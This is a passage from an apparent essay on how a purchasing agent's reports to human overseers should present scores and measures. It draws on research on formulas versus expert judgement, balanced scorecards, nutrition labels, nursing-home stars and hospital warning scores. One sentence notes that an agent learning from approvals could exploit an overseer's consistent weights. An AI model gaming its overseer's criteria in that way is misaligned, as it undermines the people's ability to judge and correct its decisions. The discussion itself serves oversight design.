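| Dawes: student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
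| Dawes: student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Dawes: faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Dawes: values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Yu and Kuncel: job performance, company A | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Yu and Kuncel: job performance, company B, sample 1 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Yu and Kuncel: job performance, company B, sample 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

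The last column overstates how well the fitted weights predict, because they were fitted to the same cases they are tested on. Dawes also reports results for weights fitted on some students and tested on others, and there equal weights do slightly better than the fitted ones. Some of the human figures are uncertain too. For example, the 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students.

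Even the formulas that outperform people predict rather little. A dean told Dawes that a formula's correlation of 0.4 with the outcome was no better than the committee's 0.2, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in the outcome and 0.2 for only 4%, and asked why anyone should expect the remaining 84% to be predictable. He is right that the formula is the better choice, but an overseer comparing scores of 6.3 and 6.0 cannot tell from them how much of the outcome they leave unexplained.

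### Why the experts lose

The usual explanation is that people apply their own weights inconsistently. The head of procurement might care most about savings on the day she gets her budget, and most about worker safety on the day after a factory fire is in the news. Psychologists separate this from other causes of error with the lens model, which Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) give in a simplified form:

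rₐ ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here rₐ is the accuracy of a person's judgements, G is how well her weights agree with the best ones, Rₑ is how well the measures can predict the outcome, and Rₛ is how consistently she applies her weights. If G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.7, her accuracy is about 0.38. A formula that applied her typical weights every time would have an Rₛ of 1 and an accuracy of 0.54, even though it uses no knowledge that she lacks.

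Dawes reports that formulas built to imitate a person's judgments nearly always do better than that person. Lewis Goldberg built one for each of 29 clinical psychologists who were diagnosing patients from a personality test, and 26 of the formulas did better than their psychologist. The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers who tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their formulas 72%. After Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios, most of the formulas did better than the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time.

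Yu and Kuncel estimated how much inconsistency reduces accuracy by drawing new random weights for every candidate. Average accuracy fell to 0.09 at company A, and to 0.16 and 0.12 in the two samples from company B. The psychologists at company B had scored 0.16 and 0.13, hardly better than the random weights. But Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to analyse each psychologist separately, so some of what looks like inconsistency may be disagreement between psychologists who were each fairly consistent. A hospital with five procurement officers would have both inconsistency and disagreement, and a shared formula would remove them.

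In every one of these tasks, a person chose the measures and knew which direction was good on each, and the random weights would have been useless without that. Dawes thinks experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. His best example is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

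People also notice things that a formula's designer left out. In Meehl's example, a formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who sees the cast on his broken leg would expect him to stay home. Yu and Kuncel accept that rare facts of this kind can justify overruling a formula. They add that people think they have found such facts too often, because a vivid detail makes a good story, and the resulting mistakes tend to cancel out the gains.

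### When the weights matter after all

If random weights do nearly as well as the best ones, it may seem pointless to argue over whether worker safety should get 33% or 36%. The robustness that Dawes describes depends on the measures not pulling against each other, however. Take two measures X and Y with equal variance and a correlation of r. One designer uses the score X + 2Y and another uses 2X + Y. The correlation between their scores is

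(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When r is 0, the correlation between the two scores is 0.80, a figure Dawes also gives. It rises to 0.93 when r is 0.5, so the choice of weights hardly matters. But it drops to 0.5 when r is −0.5, and to 0 when r is −0.8.

Students who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but among the purchasing agent's three plans, the cheap one is bad for workers and the safe one is expensive. The correlation between savings and worker safety across the plans is about −0.98. This is typical of a good shortlist, because once an agent has discarded every plan that is inferior to another, each remaining plan gives up something. An overseer therefore doesn't need to be careful about weights when she screens a thousand ordinary suppliers, but she does when she chooses among the last three plans.

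The ellipses in the table show a further limit. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value from its size, shape and shade by multiplying the three measures in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum ignores these interactions between the measures, yet its correlation with the true values was 0.97. That high overall correlation can hide large errors in lopsided cases, which are the ones that concern an overseer worried about plans like A. For example, the experimenters' formula gives a value of 48 to an item with measures of 4, 4 and 4, but only 21 to one with measures of 10, 1 and 1, although both sets add up to 12.

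All these experiments also had an outcome to check judgments against, such as a grade or a bankruptcy, but nothing that happens later will show how much worker safety should count against savings. Dawes's example of a decision about values comes from Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers told Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman that three effects mattered: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally and found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use. The city council adopted it.

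Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, and it was certainly better than two camps arguing over bullets they didn't understand. But much of the benefit came from the separate ratings. They alone ruled out all but eight of the bullets, because every other bullet was dominated on stopping power and harm. The two kinds of risk were also almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three effects equally gave harm about two thirds of the total weight. That might have been a fine choice, but it resulted from how the policymakers happened to divide up their list of effects.

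### Measures that readers neglect

People who get separate measures weight them inconsistently and can also ignore some of them altogether. Accounting researchers found the second problem with the balanced scorecard, a company report that sets financial measures beside measures of customers, internal processes and learning. Each division of a company is supposed to have some measures that fit its own strategy and others that all divisions share. Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested whether evaluators use both kinds.

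In one experiment, 58 MBA students read the scorecards of two divisions of a clothing company and rated each division's manager. Each scorecard had 16 measures, four in each of four areas. In every area, two measures appeared on both scorecards and two were unique to the division. Managers got higher ratings when their division did better on the shared measures, but not noticeably higher ratings when it did better on its unique ones. Taylor (2004), summarizing the experiment, concludes that evaluators still rely on "common, financial measures". The design doesn't support the word "financial", because the shared measures were spread evenly across the four areas. The students seem to have used whatever measures let them compare the two divisions directly, such as sales growth, and passed over those that appeared on only one scorecard, such as catalogue orders with errors.

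The hospital's agent could easily cause the same problem. Every supplier has a price, but only one might report heat stress in its factory, and only one other might report the age of its ships, so the head of procurement would probably compare prices.

Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, suspected that the original differences were too small to notice. Lipe and Salterio's good and bad results differed by only about four percentage points, and even the bad ones beat their targets. Gagne and colleagues reused the materials but put each result 20% above or 20% below target. This time the unique measures had a clear effect:

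| Average rating out of 100 | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Shared measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

With only 38 usable participants, the experiment is too small to be conclusive. The participants had also practised building a scorecard beforehand, and Gagne and colleagues changed both the size of the gaps and whether results could miss the target, so we can't tell which change mattered. Still, the two results are reasonably consistent. Readers of a dashboard notice a figure that is plainly bad, even if it has no counterpart elsewhere, and tend to miss moderate differences that take effort to interpret.

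Later experiments mostly confirmed this neglect of unique measures and looked for ways to reduce it. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004) found that evaluators gave more weight to measures linked to a division's strategy than to shared ones, but only if they had information explaining the link. Humphreys and Trotman (2011) found that this information removed the bias when every measure was linked to the strategy, but not when only some were. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004) got evaluators to use the unique measures more by making them justify their ratings to a superior, or by adding an outside auditor's assurance that the figures were sound. Kang and Fredin (2012) used feedback that reminded evaluators why all the measures mattered. An agent could supply most of this with little effort, for example by writing one line beside "heat stress" about why the hospital asked for it, but the organisation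 has to impose the duty to justify a decision.

### Figures that are hard to judge

A reader may want to use a measure but not know what a good value is. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller, but those who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Without a comparison, the less important feature decided the price, because few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad.

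Hsee found similar reversals with gifts. When people judged only one gift each, they rated the giver of a $45 scarf as more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf. Andrew Vonasch and colleagues repeated several of Hsee's gift and product studies in 2023 and mostly got the same results.

An overseer who reviews an agent's purchases one at a time is in the same position as the students who saw one dictionary. She knows what $400,000 means, but she may not know whether 2.1 injuries per 200,000 hours is normal for a glove factory. If she doesn't, she gives the price more weight than she would want to if she thought about it. A single score has the same weakness, since she can't interpret a 6.3 any more easily without knowing what other plans get. Either kind of report needs a comparison, such as the industry average or the last ten contracts.

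Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) tested presentation more directly in three experiments, published in full as *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), in which 303 adults chose between hospitals. People who got less information understood the important figures better and more often chose a high-quality hospital. More people also chose well when the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate, and when they worded measures so that a higher number was always better. The effects were particularly strong among people who were bad with numbers.

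These results help dashboard designers, but they also make dashboards somewhat less appealing. Somebody had to decide which measure was "more important" before making it easier to read. Bold type, colours and position all affect how much a measure counts with the reader, so a dashboard also has weights, although nobody has written them down.

The benefit of cutting information is less certain than the benefit of making it clearer. AcademyHealth describes an experiment with about 800 people in which fewer of them chose the best physician as the task became more complex. But the versions of the task differed in both the number of physicians and the amount of information about each, so the extra measures may not explain the whole decline. *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* (Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that varied only the amount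 of information. It showed 414 Dutch people 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about three hospitals that offered hip and knee surgery. The number of facts had a slight effect on comprehension and none on which hospital people chose. Age and reading skill mattered more.

The Dutch test was easy, however, because Zwijnenberg and colleagues had designed one hospital to match or beat the others on every fact. Somebody who read any three rows would still pick it. More rows can do harm when different options are better on different rows, as with the agent's three plans, but this experiment didn't test that case.

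### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Companies use measures to track goals such as customer satisfaction, and managers sometimes forget that the measures are not the goals themselves. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler call this surrogation. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they had participants act as managers of a company with a stated strategy and measures meant to capture it, and tested whether their decisions served the strategy or only the measures. Participants paid on one measure of a strategic goal were more likely to treat the measure as the goal than those paid on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found less surrogation among participants who had helped choose the strategy.

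Surrogation differs from deliberate gaming because someone who surrogates believes she is pursuing the real goal. The cabinet minister who raised his country's business ranking with a few simple laws, by contrast, knew he hadn't changed much.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler compared one measure of a goal with several measures of the same goal. Their experiments are often taken as an argument against single scores, but they did not compare a score that averages savings, reliability and worker safety with a dashboard that gives one figure for each. An overseer with that dashboard could come to treat the agent's safety rating as worker safety itself, just as an overseer with a single score could come to treat 6.3 as how good the plan is. The experiments better support reporting worker safety through two or three figures, such as injuries, inspection results and complaints from workers, because a reader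 who sees the figures disagree is reminded that none of them is worker safety itself.

The participants were managers whose own pay depended on the measures. The head of procurement is under the same pressure if her bonus depends on the agent's score, and she would be wise to refuse such a bonus. If she has a fixed salary, that pressure is mostly absent. In either case, it may help if she takes part in choosing the measures, which is another reason not to accept a vendor's defaults.

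### Judging each dimension first

People are good at rating single dimensions but bad at combining them, so an obvious procedure is to have them only rate. Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004), in *Debiasing Balanced Scorecard Evaluations*, tested this as a remedy for the neglect of unique measures. Evaluators rated each measure on the scorecard separately, and a formula with preset weights then combined the ratings. With this procedure, the unique measures influenced the evaluations along with the shared ones.

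Arithmetic guarantees part of that result, because any change in the rating of a positively weighted measure changes the total. But it does not guarantee that the evaluators' separate ratings would respond to the unique measures, and they did. The evaluators could interpret those figures when they had to, so the neglect arises when people form an overall impression. However, Roberts and colleagues had to fix the weights beforehand, and a formula does not correct bad weights.

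In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a version that leaves the last step to people, called the "mediating assessments protocol". The decision-makers first agree on a short list of assessments that the decision depends on. People then make each assessment from the facts, as independently of the others as possible. The decision-makers discuss the whole and decide only after all the assessments are complete, and they may use intuition at that point. At the hospital, a safety specialist would rate the suppliers' factories without knowing the prices, and a buyer would rate the savings without knowing about the factories. The head of procurement would see both ratings before anyone had said which plan they liked. This order guards against the halo effect, in which a good first impression influences every later judgement.

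In the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's recruit interviews, which had barely predicted who would make a good soldier. He had interviewers ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving on to the next. The interviewers then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score did as well as the sum.

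Yu and Kuncel's data conflict with this. Their psychologists also rated seven dimensions before giving an overall rating. In the first sample from company B, the overall rating correlated 0.16 with later performance, while the plain sum of the seven ratings correlated 0.33. Einhorn's doctors coded the biopsies first too, and their overall ratings still had no predictive value. Perhaps these experts had already formed an impression of the candidate or patient and didn't keep the dimensions separate, whereas Kahneman's interviewers had to. But the evidence for scoring dimensions separately is clearly stronger than the evidence for trusting intuition afterwards.

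Yu and Kuncel suggest compromises that people may accept more readily than a formula alone. The experts could choose the weights and let the formula apply them, or the formula could screen the options and the experts could choose among the best few. Another possibility is to average several people's judgements, which cancels out some of the inconsistency. For an agent's report, the simplest adaptation would be to withhold the overall score until the overseer has rated each dimension herself. She could then compare her total with the agent's, and if their ratings for worker safety differed, she would know to look there. This only makes sense for contracts that are worth the extra time.

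### Judgements over months

Most participants in the scorecard and hospital experiments made one or two judgements about fictional organisations in a single sitting. An overseer who approves contracts for a year could do better, because she would learn what a normal injury rate looks like and get used to the unfamiliar measure. She could also do worse, because after two hundred uneventful reports she might stop reading everything except the price. A half-hour experiment cannot detect that change. Surrogation might also grow with practice, since the longer somebody works with a measure, the less often she has reason to think about what it stands for.

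Critics said that experts might do better than formulas at predicting distant outcomes. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should get worse faster than people. His argument is convincing as long as whatever is being predicted doesn't adapt to the formula. The graduate students had earned their grades without knowing Dawes's weights. But a purchasing agent that learns from its overseer's approvals can adapt to any weights she applies consistently, so the consistency that makes a formula accurate also makes it easier to exploit.

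The experiments may also miss rare disasters, because they measured accuracy across ordinary candidates, patients and firms. That is the right test for someone who wants good decisions on average. But if one contract in a thousand conceals something terrible, a sample of 200 contracts, about the size of Yu and Kuncel's smallest, has an 82% chance of containing no such contract. A formula could beat every expert on that sample and still fail to flag the contract where the hospital most needed someone to step in.

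## Trials of summary labels, star ratings and warning scores

Outside the laboratory, shoppers, families choosing nursing homes and hospital nurses have acted on real summaries for months or years.

### Food labels in French supermarkets

In 2016 French health authorities had to choose between four front-of-pack nutrition labels, and they asked researchers to test them in shops. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial. Two labels were summaries. Nutri-Score graded each food from A to E, in colours from green to dark orange, and SENS put it in one of four coloured groups with advice on how often or how much to eat. The other two showed energy, fat, sugars and salt separately. Nutri-Repère used blue bars to show each nutrient's share of an adult's daily needs, and Nutri-Couleurs gave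 the same figures but coloured each nutrient red, amber or green.

In 40 randomly chosen supermarkets, ten for each of four types of label, research assistants stuck 1.9 million labels on bread, pastries, tinned meals and fresh prepared foods such as pizza. Another 20 supermarkets served as controls. Dubois and colleagues used loyalty-card records to compare what about 172,000 customers bought in the last six weeks of the trial with what they bought in the same weeks of 2015. They measured nutritional quality with a score from Britain's Food Standards Agency, which runs from −15 (best) to 40 (worst).

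Interviewers also asked shoppers in 20 of the stores to rank three products by nutritional quality. Before the trial, they told shoppers to use the nutrition table on the back of the pack. During the trial, they told shoppers in the stores with labels to use the label.

| Label | What it shows | Shoppers who noticed it | Correct rankings, before and during | Extra purchases of the healthiest third of foods, per 1,000 shoppers in each category |
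|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | one grade | 48% | 56%, 89% | 21 |
| SENS | one of four groups | 46% | 65%, 79% | 6 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | nutrients, in traffic-light colours | 31% | 61%, 28% | 12 |
| Nutri-Repère | nutrients, in one colour | 37% | 61%, 21% | 9 |
| None (control) | – | – | 55%, 52% | – |

In the last column, only the Nutri-Score figure is clearly different from zero. It represents a 14% increase in purchases of the healthiest foods, but that is only one extra product for every 48 shoppers in each category over six weeks. Purchases of the least healthy third did not noticeably change. The average quality of a basket improved by 0.142 points, or 2.5%, which could have been chance (p = 0.097).

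Dubois and colleagues found no significant difference in what people bought between the two summary labels taken together and the two nutrient labels taken together. One of the summary labels, SENS, had almost no effect, although the trial is often described as a victory for the single grade. The other, Nutri-Score, has letters, familiar colours and a ruler that shows all five grades on every pack, and nobody can tell from this trial which of these features mattered.

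The rankings favour the summaries much more strongly. Shoppers who used the nutrient labels did far worse than shoppers who used the table on the back, even though the labels are meant to make that table easier to read. But the comparison is slightly unfair. Dubois and colleagues defined the correct order by the Food Standards Agency's score, and Nutri-Score's designers had adapted their grades from the same system, so shoppers who ranked products by Nutri-Score grade would tend to get the right answer. SENS uses a different formula, so a shopper could read it properly and still be marked wrong.

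Shoppers who knew which products were healthier did not necessarily buy them, since they could still prefer others. With SENS, 79% ranked the products correctly, against 28% with Nutri-Couleurs, but SENS was no better at getting people to buy healthy food.

The effects in the supermarkets were also much smaller than those in a laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues. In the experiment, people shopped from a paper catalogue of 290 products, first without labels and then with them, and had to buy some of what they chose. Nutri-Score improved their baskets by 2.65 points, almost 19 times as much as in the supermarkets. Across the four labels, the laboratory effects were 17 times larger on average. The participants had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, every product had a label, and they knew that researchers were watching. None of this was true in the supermarkets,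 where manufacturers could also decline to take part.

The laboratory results did put the best two labels in the right order, with Nutri-Score first and Nutri-Couleurs second. So experiments on report formats may identify the better format fairly reliably while giving a poor estimate of how much better it is. The size of the difference can matter a great deal for policy. Other researchers had used the laboratory figures to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths a year in France, and Dubois and colleagues suggest redoing that calculation with the smaller effects.

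Nutri-Score worked best on fresh prepared foods, whose nutritional quality varies most, and had no measurable effect on bread, whose quality varies least. Four categories are too few to establish a pattern, but a label can plausibly redirect shoppers only when the shelf holds a clearly better option. A grade would likewise be of little use to an overseer choosing between three nearly identical contracts for gloves.

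### Stars for American nursing homes

Families choosing a nursing home in the United States had a public dashboard for a decade before they had a score. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, opened a website called Nursing Home Compare in 1998. The site started with inspection results and gradually added staffing levels and clinical measures, such as the share of residents with pressure sores. It had 19 clinical measures by 2008. Studies of this period found that the published information affected families' choices slightly or not at all. In December 2008 the agency added ratings of one to five stars and kept the separate measures in a less prominent place on the site.

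Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) used data from 2005 to 2010 to test whether star ratings changed demand for nursing homes. They calculated how many stars each home would have had before 2008 to account for what families already knew about its quality. After the ratings appeared, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share, so a home with 10% of local admissions would have dropped to 9.2%. Five-star homes gained more than 6%, and the market share of homes with two, three or four stars changed little.

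This is fairly direct evidence that adding a score to a dashboard can influence readers, because most of the information behind the stars was already public. But the stars launched nationwide at once, so there was no control group, and publicity around the launch could explain some of the change.

Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*, got around this problem by comparing homes just above a star cutoff with homes just below it. The agency awards stars at fixed point cutoffs, so a home can miss a star by a point or two. Six months after the launch, homes that got four stars instead of three, or five instead of four, had gained admissions, particularly if they had empty beds or nearby competitors. Getting two stars instead of one made no difference. Low-rated homes tend to be in poorer areas and to have more residents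 on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so perhaps their residents' families had fewer homes to choose from.

The method works because homes on either side of a cutoff are nearly the same, so families who picked the home with the extra star probably benefited little. Their choices show how strongly a rounded score can influence readers even when the underlying difference is trivial. A head of procurement might likewise favor a four-star supplier over a three-star one when their underlying scores differ by only 0.1 points.

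### How a home could earn two more stars

The overall rating starts with the home's stars for health inspections. The agency adds a star if the staffing rating is four or five stars and higher than the inspection rating, and removes one if the staffing rating is one star. It then adds a star if the rating for clinical measures is five stars, and removes one if it is one star. A home with one star for inspections can gain only one more, however high its other ratings, and a home on the agency's list of persistently poor performers can't have more than three overall.

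A home with three stars for inspections, four for staffing and five for its clinical measures therefore gets five stars overall. When the ratings began, the two extra stars would have come entirely from figures the home supplied. Homes reported their own staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, and the agency did little or nothing to check the staffing or clinical figures. The agency knew this was a weakness, and gave inspections the largest role because independent inspectors carried them out.

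Later research justified that caution. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites work by Sanghavi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, who found that homes across the country substantially underreported at least some of the problems that the clinical measures track. Earlier government reports had found large inconsistencies between homes' assessments and medical records, though mostly in small samples. Underreporting doesn't prove that a home cheated, because careless record-keeping can also lose cases. But each missing case makes the home look better, and Perraillon and colleagues' results suggest that looking better attracts residents.

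The agency now takes staffing figures from payroll data. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* explains that these data made possible a major revision of the staffing stars in July 2022. Most of the clinical measures still come from the homes. A family that looks at the inspection stars separately can at least rely on information that somebody checked, but the overall stars mix it with unchecked information. An agent's report could avoid this by marking which figures come from an outside source and which from the agent.

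Even accurate stars might not lead families to the best home. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings and the Variation* found that a home's stars were only weakly associated with how often its residents had emergency visits or hospital stays that better care might have prevented. The stars also leave out residents' opinions. *HOW IS THE NURSING HOME QUALITY OF CARE ALIGNED WITH THE QUALITY* (Kwon and Bowblis, 2023), a study of 701 homes in Ohio, found that homes with more satisfied residents were more likely to have four or five stars, but the match was far from perfect.

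Component ratings can also hide information. Peterson and Bowblis (2023), in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, studied 15,499 homes and found that routine inspections and complaint investigations give different pictures of a home. The agency merges the two into the inspection stars, so a family that ignores the overall rating and checks those stars still cannot see the difference. Each line of a dashboard may also be a single score, so somebody has to decide how far to break the results down.

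### A hospital score with a second trigger

Nurses in most British hospitals use a hybrid report to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains the current version. A nurse measures six vital signs and gives each 0 points if it is normal and up to 3 if it is far from normal. She adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and the total can run from 0 to 20. Here are two invented patients:

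| Sign | Patient 1 | Points | Patient 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 98% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | no | 0 | no | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 | 88 | 3 |
| Pulse | 95 | 1 | 70 | 0 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.5 | 0 | 36.8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** | | **3** |

A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or a specialist nurse, and a total of 7 or more calls for an emergency team. Patient 1 gets an urgent review although none of her signs is alarming alone. Patient 2's total is too low for an urgent review, but a single sign that scores 3, which the chart colours red, triggers a review whatever the total. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), after a single red score the nurse must check the patient at least hourly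 and inform the medical team, who decide whether the patient needs more care.

The red trigger resembles a floor, since normal readings elsewhere can't cancel it, but it only brings a doctor to the bedside without dictating a decision. When the Royal College introduced the score in 2012, a red reading counted as seriously as a total of 5. The doctors and nurses who designed the score had no statistics to support this rule, but they thought nobody should ignore a pulse of 40 just because everything else looked fine.

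Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested the rule on 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 stays in Portsmouth's hospitals. They checked how often a patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly into intensive care within 24 hours of a reading. If the odds of one of these events at a total of 5 are set at 1, the odds for lower totals were:

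| Total | With a red sign | Without a red sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A red sign may add some risk at a given total, but the differences between the two columns were not statistically significant, and the total mattered more. The 2012 rule treated patients 1 and 2 alike, although patient 2, with one red sign and nothing else, belongs to a group with about a quarter of the odds of patient 1's group.

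The extra trigger would also have added many calls for few extra detections. Calling a doctor only at totals of 5 or more would have produced 220 calls a day and preceded 93.6% of the bad outcomes. Adding the red trigger would have raised these figures to 307 calls and 96.3%. Detected outcomes would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, so the hospitals would have needed nearly a thousand extra calls for each additional patient detected, compared with about 74 calls per patient at totals of 5 or more. Doctors who answer that many extra calls have less time for patients at greater risk, and may start to take the alarms less seriously.

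These figures probably understate the value of the red trigger somewhat. Nurses in Portsmouth could call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal reading is more likely to worry a nurse than several mildly abnormal ones. If doctors rescued some of those patients, red signs would look less dangerous in the records than they were. The data also come from a single hospital trust. Some of Jarvis's co-authors had helped develop the score that NEWS is based on and held shares in the company that sold the recording software.

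The Royal College accepted the main finding. In 2017 it kept the red trigger but ranked it below a total score of 5. Jarvis and colleagues had also suggested setting a more extreme threshold for each sign, or checking a patient with a red sign more often without calling a doctor. An organisation could try the same options for an agent's warnings. It could test a proposed warning threshold on several years of old contracts, count the extra warnings for each additional failure caught, and then decide whether a warning should stop a purchase or just prompt a second look.

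### Totals against single signs

Some hospitals have relied only on extreme values of single vital signs to decide when to call an emergency team. The Royal College objects that a patient could reach a NEWS total of 12, which means very high risk, without a single red sign, if all five signs that can score 2 do so and the patient is on extra oxygen. In *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues compared NEWS with 44 sets of single-sign criteria in almost 104,000 admissions. NEWS distinguished well between patients at high and low risk, while the single-sign criteria set off many alarms.

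A purchasing agent that reported only exceptions would have the same weakness. A supplier that was slightly late, slightly overpriced and slightly careless about safety might never trigger a warning, even if the combination was worse than one serious fault.

The points in a warning score don't need to be very exact. *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning* (2015) tested a version of NEWS that reduced the points to yes or no. Of the scores compared, only the standard NEWS did better. This fits Dawes's finding that crude weights do surprisingly well, which holds here because vital signs tend to become abnormal together. The simpler version might cause fewer addition errors, but it could greatly increase the number of calls.

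Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), however, report in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* that the single-sign system at their hospital in North Chicago outperformed NEWS and brought a faster response. They attribute this partly to a lower threshold for calling the emergency team, which under NEWS is usually called at a score of 7. A lower threshold brings help sooner under any system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of watching single signs. The researchers also run the system they recommend.

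Gazmuri and colleagues' more important criticism is that NEWS lacks consistent evidence of better outcomes for patients. The Royal College says that evidence of saved lives is beginning to emerge. Its working group had recognised from the start that outcomes are hard to interpret, because if patients do badly, the score may have missed them, or the doctors may have come too late or done the wrong thing. Jarvis and colleagues measured whether a call would have preceded a death, not whether the call would have prevented it.

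### When the score points to the wrong treatment

The original NEWS could even encourage a harmful treatment. In some patients, usually those with chronic lung disease, the lungs don't clear enough carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can make this dangerously worse. Their oxygen saturation should be 88% to 92%, but the original score treated anything below 96% as abnormal for everyone. A patient at 90% got 3 points. If a nurse gave him oxygen until he reached 96%, he lost those 3 points and gained 2 for being on oxygen. His total fell by a point, so he looked better on the score even though the treatment had put him in danger.

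The Royal College responded in 2017 with a separate scale for these patients. On the new scale, a reading of 90% without oxygen scores 0, and 96% on oxygen scores 4 in total. A doctor or another qualified person has to decide which scale applies and write it in the patient's notes so that the nurse knows which to use. A purchasing agent's ratings could mislead in a similar way if blood products and printer paper shared one scale for delivery times. The agent would appear to do well by paying extra to get paper overnight.

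The oxygen problem arose without anyone gaming the score. The score was wrong for that patient, so a nurse who trusted it could do harm, and following it more faithfully could increase the harm. For this reason the Royal College tells staff that their own concern about a patient always overrides a low score. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites Langkjaer and colleagues' finding that neither nurses' judgement nor a warning score is enough alone to identify deteriorating patients. Nurses also have information that the score lacks. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* describes how experienced emergency staff combine vital signs with a patient's symptoms, distress and general appearance. An overseer who sees only the agent's report has no comparable information, so it is harder for her to notice when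 a score is wrong.

Doctors could recognise the oxygen problem because they agreed on what they wanted for the patient. Most shoppers accept that a healthier pizza is better if the taste and price are the same, and families want their relatives to be safe and well looked after. An agent's overseers may not agree on what they want. The hospital group's finance director might call a warning about conditions in a glove factory a false alarm, while its ethics committee calls it the most useful line in the report.

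## Hospital league tables and school report cards in England

In September 2024 the British government abolished the single grade that inspectors gave each state school in England. Ten weeks later it announced that it would rank England's hospitals. It promised that both reforms would give the public clearer information, although the first split a score into its parts and the second combined separate measures into a score.

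### The end of the headline grade

Ofsted, which inspects England's schools, used to give each school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In November 2022 it inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading. Inspectors judged teaching, behaviour and personal development to be good, but leadership to be inadequate because of failings in safeguarding, the procedures that protect children from harm. Under Ofsted's rules, that made the whole school inadequate. The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before the report was published, and a coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

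The rule that lowered the school's grade was a floor, which is easy to justify because good lessons don't make up for failing to keep children safe. But parents who saw only the word "inadequate" couldn't tell whether the school had failed at safety, at teaching or at everything. At the time, the government also had to order any council-run school graded inadequate to become an academy, usually under new management. When ministers dropped the headline grade, they argued that it gave parents little information and put schools under great pressure.

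For the next year, inspectors kept giving four separate judgements on the old scale. Chantler-Hicks reported in *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* that the first results showed more schools doing well on behaviour, personal development and leadership. The schools may have been better, or inspectors may have been more willing to give a high grade once it no longer fed into an overall verdict. The mix of schools inspected also changes from year to year.

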